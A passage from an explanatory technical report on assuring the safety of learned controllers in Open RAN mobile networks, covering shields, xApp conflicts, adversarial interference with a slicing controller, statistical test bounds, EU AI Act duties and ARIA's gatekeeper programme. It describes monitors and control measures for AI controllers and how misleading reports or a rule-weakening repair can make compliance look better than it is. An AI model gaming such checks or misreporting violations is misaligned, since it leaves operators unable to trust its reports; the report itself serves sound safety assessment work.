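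Kwon and colleagues trained the robots with physical quantities between 0.3 and 1.7 times a normal value, then tested them outside that range, at 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times normal. In these tests, the shield and a training method that discourages risky actions together achieved high rewards and low violation rates. The full safety check ran at 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. The quantities changed only between episodes, so the tests don't show how well the shield works when conditions change suddenly during an episode.

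Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, monitor logical assumptions. In their example, a pump must run when the water in a mine is high and stay off when there is methane. Both rules can hold only under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, a checker pauses the learner and starts a repair. The repair program first weakens the assumption to fit the observation. If no controller can then keep all the rules, the program weakens the rules too. It then computes a new shield.

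The earlier rule for two slices has the same form, and its assumption fails when requests total more than 100 blocks. The repair might keep the full requirement for an emergency slice and relax it for the other. The paper's "perfect logical compliance" can therefore mean compliance with rules that the program has weakened. An operator would need to approve in advance which rules the software may relax. The checker also reacts only after the assumption has failed, and a base station can't pause its service while the repair runs.

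### Two safe controllers, one violation

Another controller on the same cells can invalidate a shield's model even if nothing else in the network changes. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) considers four common programs, for handover, load balancing, coverage and energy saving, and distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- Direct: two programs request incompatible values for the same parameter, such as a cell's transmit power.
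- Indirect: one program changes its own parameter and thereby worsens a KPI that belongs to another, through a known relation.
- Implicit: a change affects a KPI although the list of known relations contains no link between them.

The definitions of these terms are not settled. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) describes an indirect conflict as several programs changing different parameters to improve the same KPI. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticizes the official definitions for not clearly distinguishing indirect conflicts from implicit ones.

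An indirect conflict can break a requirement even when each controller passes its own safety check. For example, a phone at the edge of a cell may have a signal 5 dB above the minimum. A tilt controller is about to move the antenna from 3° to 9°, which lowers the phone's signal by 4.3 dB according to the earlier formula. An energy-saving controller is about to halve the transmit power, which reduces the signal by 3 dB. Either change alone would keep the signal above the minimum, but both together would leave it 2.3 dB below.

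| Change | Loss | Signal relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt only | 4.3 dB | +0.7 dB |
| Power only | 3.0 dB | +2.0 dB |
| Both | 7.3 dB | -2.3 dB |

Each controller's shield allows that controller's change because the shield's model treats the other controller's setting as fixed. If both controllers act in the same interval, the phone's signal falls below the minimum and the phone may lose service.

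The standard Open RAN response is a conflict manager in the near-real-time controller. According to *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025), it may give one program priority and reject the others' conflicting decisions. One method in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* compares each new request with settings already allowed for related parameters. This would catch the power cut in the example if someone had listed tilt and power as related. It might also reject a harmless combination, since a phone with a 10 dB margin could tolerate both changes. A conflict rule therefore doesn't replace checking the requirement itself.

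Other tools look for conflicts without such a list. PACIFISTA, which *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) summarizes, runs programs in a test environment, measures how severely they interfere, and uses the results to determine which may operate together. A retrained program needs a new test. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) describes a method that infers from network measurements which parameters affect which KPIs, and can alert the operator or trigger a countermeasure. The method can only infer relations that have appeared in the measurements, so a rare combination of settings may cause its first violation without warning.

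### Shields for several controllers

A joint shield could allow either change in the example and block the pair, but, as with neighbouring antennas, it soon has too many combinations to check. Having the controllers take turns takes much less computation. If the tilt controller acts first, the remaining margin is 0.7 dB, so the power controller's shield blocks the power cut. This requires a lock that lets only one controller act at a time, and a new measurement after each change. It works for tilt and power settings that change every few minutes, but is hardly practical for several xApps that each act every 10 milliseconds.

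A shield can also treat the other controllers as opponents that may make any possible move. Könighofer and colleagues do this for agents that share a space, computing the risk of each action over all the movements the other agents could make. The method doesn't need the other controllers to cooperate, but it can leave very few allowed actions. If the energy-saving controller can cut power by 6 dB, the phone with a 5 dB margin may lose service at any tilt setting, so no setting is safe.

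Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids both the joint calculation and this extreme caution. The engineer divides the 5 dB margin, for example into 3 dB for tilt and 2 dB for power. The tilt shield assumes that the power loss never exceeds 2 dB and guarantees that the tilt loss never exceeds 3 dB, and the power shield does the reverse. A loss of 3 dB permits tilts of up to 8°, since $12 \times (5/10)^2 = 3$. The shields now block halving the power, and they block a tilt of 9° even at full power. The fixed division rules out some good settings so that each controller can act independently.

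The argument is sound, even though each shield relies on the other, because the requirement is a safety property and each shield can enforce its own limit at every step. Both limits hold at the start, and if they have held so far, neither shield can be the first to break them. The same reasoning fails for liveness properties. For example, if each of two slicing controllers must release spare blocks at some point after the other has done so, both can wait forever without breaking their own rule.

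This division also limits the work after an update. If a supplier replaces the energy-saving program, an engineer has to show that the new version stays within the 2 dB limit, or keep a shield around it that enforces the limit, but the tilt shield's proof doesn't need to change. Adding a third program that affects the same signal, such as one that reshapes the beam, ends both guarantees until that program also has a share of the margin.

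### False measurements and deliberate interference

Shields and monitors both depend on measurements. If a counter gets stuck at a good value, a violation monitor will report too few violations, so an unusually low count should also raise an alarm. At a predicted violation rate of 1%, the chance of no violations in 690 independent decisions, about a week, is 0.1%. If measurement errors are small and have a known limit, the shield can use a stricter threshold. For example, if coverage readings may be wrong by up to 2 percentage points and the requirement is 95%, the shield should treat any reading below 97% as low.

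*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) simulates deliberate interference with a learned slicing controller. A single cell served three slices, one each for broadband, low-latency traffic and large numbers of simple devices. An attacker with limited capacity disrupted some of the transmissions. The failed transmissions directly harmed service and also lowered the controller's rewards, so it learned from misleading feedback.

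Without the attack, all three slices met their service agreements almost all the time. During it, the low-latency and device slices had severe and persistent violations, while the average effect on the broadband slice was small. After the attack ended, the broadband slice recovered fastest, and the controller's reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been attacked.

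Part of the delay comes from the service agreement, which requires the low-latency slice to have at least 95% of its requests served over the last 20 time slots. The slice makes a request in 40% of slots, so a typical window contains eight requests, and one failure lowers the share served to 87.5%. The slice then stays in violation of the agreement until that failure drops out of the window, even if the controller makes no further mistakes.

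The controller recovered because it kept learning after the interference stopped. Tashman and Cherkaoui did not test a shield, a drift monitor, a fallback, or an attack that continues or returns. In a live network, an operator could freeze the policy's weights when a drift monitor raises an alarm and exclude records collected during the alarm from later training and model estimation. This would keep the controller from learning from the interference, but it would not restore the disrupted transmissions.

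False reports are harder to notice than disrupted service. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite earlier work in which a malicious cell reported false KPIs and obtained more than its fair share of resource blocks. A monitor that relies on the same reports would not detect this, so it needs a second source that the suspect cell doesn't control, such as measurements from phones or neighbouring cells.

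## Judging a claim of assurance

Suppose a supplier offers an operator a tilt controller and claims that it causes fewer than one violation in 10,000 decisions. The operator has to decide whether to let it act on live cells, and a regulator may later ask how the operator decided. It is sensible to look first for the failures that are easiest to find, and to run tests that affect customers only after the controller has passed all the others.

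### Six stages of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | How often the baseline violates the requirement, and a rough estimate for the new policy | Actions missing from the logs | The counters can't settle whether a run meets the requirement, or the logs lack the policy's usual actions |
| Simulator or digital twin | Behaviour in rare and dangerous situations | Errors in the simulator | Violations exceed the limit, or the simulator mispredicts past changes |
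| Testbed | Delays, lost messages and interface faults on real equipment | Crowds, terrain and hundreds of neighbouring cells | The controller misses a deadline, or the fallback fails to take over |
| Beside the live controller, without acting | The controller's proposals on live measurements | The effect of those proposals | It proposes a forbidden action and the shield would let it through |
| A few cells | The effect on customers | Rare faults, and learned controllers next door | Violations reach a preset number |
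| Wider release, in batches | Rarer faults and effects between cells | Later changes in the network | A batch reaches its preset number, or a drift monitor raises an alarm |

Logs come from another controller, so an engineer has to correct for its habits. The usual correction gives each logged run the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is how much more likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions. If the old policy tilts down 20% of the time in some state and the new one 90%, a single such decision has a weight of 4.5. Ten of them in a row have a weight of 3.4 million, so one logged run can decide the whole estimate. The method therefore works only for single decisions and short runs.

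An operator can use a digital twin to reject a controller before it affects any customer. *ONDT* (2026) describes a twin for testing xApps and rApps on a software copy of an Open RAN network. It tests an rApp that switches off spare cells when a learned model predicts that service won't suffer. The rApp saved about 35% of the energy, but throughput outage rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Some of this increase comes from the design, because the rApp switches a cell back on only after throughput has broken its limit and the readings have been stable for a set time. An operator that allowed only one extra percentage point of outage could reject the rApp based on this result.

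Running a new policy beside the live controller tests it only in the situations that the baseline creates. Suppose the baseline keeps the antenna with four tilt settings at 3° or 5°. The new policy may propose "down" at 5° every hour, but nobody carries out the proposal, so even a month of sensible proposals doesn't show what the policy would do at 7°.

The stopping rule for the first live cells should be a number that everyone agrees on beforehand. Suppose that 1% of cell-days (one cell observed for one day) contain a violation under the baseline controller. A four-week trial in 20 cells produces 560 cell-days, of which about 5.6 should contain a violation if the new controller is no worse. If cell-days are independent, a rule that stops the trial at the twelfth cell-day with a violation would stop such a controller about 1% of the time and one that triples the rate more than 90% of the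 time. Engineers can check this count every morning without raising the chance of a false alarm, because the count can only rise. Testing every morning whether an average is significantly worse would raise that chance with each test. A trial that changes antenna tilt also needs a separate count for the surrounding cells, because tilt affects them too.

A controller should go back to the second stage whenever its weights change, and each repeat uses part of the error budget for updates. It should go back to the first stage if there is a new requirement or a redefined counter.

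### How many trials a claim needs

In an earlier example, 300 independent test days without a violation gave a 95% upper bound of just under 1% on the daily violation probability. For any large number $n$ of such trials, the bound is close to

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The supplier's claim of fewer than one violation in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without one. As with tests of updates, a longer test that allows a few violations rejects fewer good controllers:

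| Violations allowed | Trials needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 99% | 46% |

The operator has to choose the row before the trials start. Otherwise, a supplier that sees one violation after 29,000 trials could ask for the second row and get two chances to pass. The last column shows that a controller only twice as good as claimed will usually fail the test, so a supplier needs a wide margin or a lot of data.

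Conformal methods have a similar floor. *OpenTwin* (2026) describes a gate that uses a digital twin to decide whether an energy-saving xApp may carry out an action. The gate sets its threshold from $n$ calibration segments, which are stretches of normal operation. It can't certify a violation budget below $1/(n+1)$, because a new segment like the others has a one in $n+1$ chance of being the worst of them all. A budget of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 segments. That is about a third of the 30,000 needed for the $3/n$ bound, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, while the $3/n$ bound is wrong in at most 5% of tests.

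In the tests, the gate never approved an action it should have blocked, whatever the budget. That is a measured result, however, and at a budget of 30% only the 30% limit is certified. At that budget, the gate also let through only 47% of the safe actions and achieved only 40% of the energy savings possible with the xApp.

### Why readings from one cell count for fewer

An xApp that decides every 10 milliseconds makes 30,000 decisions in five minutes. Five quiet minutes in one cell can't support the supplier's claim, even though the number of decisions is large enough, because the same phones were in the same places throughout.

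A tilt controller that decides every 15 minutes needs 312 days for 30,000 readings, and these overlap in what they reveal too. If a day contains $m$ readings and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, a common correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 96 readings a day and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 20, so the 30,000 readings count as 1,500 independent ones and the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.2%.

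A test without violations gives no information about how violations cluster, so it can't supply the $\rho$ this formula needs. An engineer can estimate $\rho$ from the baseline's past violations or from a more common event, such as single low readings, but must then assume that violations under test would cluster the same way. Counting whole days avoids this assumption. If none of 312 days contains a violation, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of days do. If every reading on such a day could be a violation, the bound per reading is also just under 1%, 96 times weaker than the supplier's claim. This calculation still assumes that the days are independent.

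Testing more cells adds much evidence only about faults that affect cells separately. One night of testing in 12,000 cells amounts to 12,000 trials of whether a local crowd disrupts the controller, but much closer to one trial of a fault in shared software or a region-wide storm. A test plan should therefore spread its trials across seasons, districts and software versions, and report the number of each.

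### What a report must state

The five parts of a guarantee come first: requirement, model or data, probability and confidence, period, and the changes that end it. To check them, a reader also needs:

- the exact version of the policy, the shield, its model and the base-station software, with a digital fingerprint of the files, so that nobody can attach an old proof to new weights;
- the requirement as a formula or program, with a few sample runs that it accepts and rejects;
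- the number of trials, the rule for treating them as independent, and every violation, including those during training;
- all the versions that the supplier tested, including the ones that failed;
- separate counts of forbidden proposals, blocked actions, executed actions and violations of the service requirement;
- results for the existing baseline and for a simple fixed rule with the same measurements;
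- the worst cells and the worst hours, next to the averages;
- the fallback, who can trigger it, and how often the network violates the requirement while it runs;
- an expiry date.

The first item is less trivial than it looks. Eftekhari and colleagues disclose that the source code and full training recipe of their original forecaster no longer exist, so nobody can rebuild their controller from scratch. They trained a second forecaster to test the forecasting method, but their controller did not use it.

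Readers can recognise some weak claims from the summary page. One presents zero forbidden commands as zero violations, although a filter that deletes forbidden commands will always bring their number to zero. This happened in FAROS, where a fixed rule gave better service. If the report compares the controller only with other learned controllers, the reader can't tell whether learning was worth the trouble.

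Violations during training are the easiest to leave out, because researchers usually evaluate the finished policy. In the aircraft task described earlier, the unshielded learner had about 40 times as many crashes while learning as in the final test. Only the final test matters if a controller trained in software, but when a controller learns on live cells, or an operator retrains it there, customers also experience the violations during training.

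### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies most of its technical requirements only to high-risk systems. These include, under Annex III, AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 defines that infrastructure by reference to the EU directive on critical entities, which lists providers of public electronic communications networks. A mobile network therefore qualifies as critical digital infrastructure, but not every program in it is a safety component.

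According to the same recital, safety components directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A controller that adjusts tilt for capacity or divides resource blocks among commercial slices serves another purpose, so it probably isn't a safety component. But the definition in Article 3 also covers a component whose failure endangers health or safety. A program that can switch off the only cell in a valley, or that sets an emergency-services slice's share of resources, could stop somebody from calling an ambulance, so its supplier would find it harder to argue that it isn't high-risk. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to decide which controllers are covered, and an operator should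 write down its reasoning for each use.

The provider of a high-risk system must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

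For a tilt policy that retrains every night, the documentation might fix the inputs, the three permitted actions, the shield, the period from which training data come and the acceptance test. It could also state how much the violation rate may change. The original assessment would then cover new weights that pass the test. It would not cover letting the policy change transmit power as well, unless the provider had planned for that. Under Article 25, an operator that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it should check whether the supplier's documentation covers retraining before it retrains a purchased xApp.

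Article 15 requires the provider to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape its later inputs. Suppose a load-balancing controller steers phones away from a weak cell. The records then show little demand in that cell, and a policy retrained on them gives it even less capacity. One way to reduce this risk is to leave a small share of decisions to the baseline, so that the training data still show what happens when phones use the cell.

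The Act sets no maximum violation rate, and for critical infrastructure the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. A regulator who wants a bound on that rate has to ask for the test evidence.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A controller in service before the date that applies to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

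### Telecom standards on testing and retraining

The industry's standards deal more with procedure. The O-RAN Alliance, which publishes the Open RAN specifications, rules out deploying an untrained model. Its technical report on AI workflows calls for training and testing before deployment, and recommends some offline training even for reinforcement learning.

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, covers the management of learned models in its specification TS 28.105. Retraining produces a new version of a model, and testing uses data that the training did not. An optional further step, emulation, runs the model in a separate environment before deployment. The specification standardises how one system requests a test from another and receives the result, but the operator sets the pass mark.

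ETSI, the European telecom standards institute, publishes 3GPP's specifications for use in Europe. Its security standard for AI, TS 104 223, requires developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. If a controller's weights change every night, someone has to define which changes count as major. A supplier can follow all of these documents and still have no bound on violations, though it would have a record of which version passed which test.

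### ARIA's attempt at quantitative guarantees

*Safeguarded AI* (2024) is a call for proposals from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. The £59 million programme aimed to supply the missing numbers. It planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' actions against a mathematical model of their surroundings and a safety specification, and produce proofs that others can verify. In network-control terms, the gatekeeper would combine the model, the requirement and the certificate in one workflow for many industries.

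Telecoms was one of the industries included from the start. The call lists three possible tasks: assigning beams in real time to save transmitter energy, managing the capacity of the links behind the base stations, and planning a network's expansion. It also gives preference to fields with an existing controller, to which a new one "could be quantitatively compared". Many papers on slicing leave out this comparison. ARIA hoped that an operator in one of the chosen industries would be using such a system in practice by 2028.

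The work was planned in two phases. In the first, about ten teams would share £5.4 million for pilots lasting 12 to 15 months. They would study customers' needs, collect data or simulators, write models by hand and design tests. In the second, two to four teams would build a working product. A guarantee for a real controller was therefore left to the second phase.

Net AI, a company that grew out of research at the University of Edinburgh, ran one pilot on saving energy in radio access networks. The university's Bayes Centre reports that the team built synthetic network datasets and realistic test environments where engineers can evaluate energy-saving decisions before applying them to live networks. These are suited to the second stage of testing and are roughly what was requested in the first phase. The team doesn't appear to have published a paper, so outsiders can't yet check how closely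 the synthetic data resemble a real network, or use them to test a rival controller.

The same article gives savings for Net AI's tools in general. The opening cites cuts of "up to 60%" in radio network energy use, but the typical figure given later is 10% to 35%, and 60% applies to individual antennas in areas with little traffic. The numbers come from the company and include no figure for lost service. This matters because, as the ONDT test showed, switching off cells can save energy while worsening customers' service. The company biases its traffic forecasts against underestimating demand, which should make the software less likely to switch off a cell that customers need, but this sets no upper limit on how often that happens.

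The second phase never opened. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, the programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, explained why he had cancelled a separate part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning. Each new frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the required abilities to arrive without ARIA's money. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

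ARIA has also changed the programme's applications. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the planned second call for physical systems such as networks and power grids will not go ahead. Existing pilots will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. The focus is now cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure. ARIA explains that strong AI systems became openly available faster than it had assumed, which made defence against attacks more urgent. That explanation gives no reason to think that guarantees for network control had proved impossible, but the decision means that the telecom pilot ended before the stage at which anyone would have tried to produce one.

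Telecom network optimisation is still on Ammann's list of possible applications. Her thesis also describes something close to what an operator needs, a single certificate for the joint behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. It raises the difficulty that a buyer who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will call for further applications in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year, so a telecom team that joined then would have months to do what the original plan had scheduled over several years.
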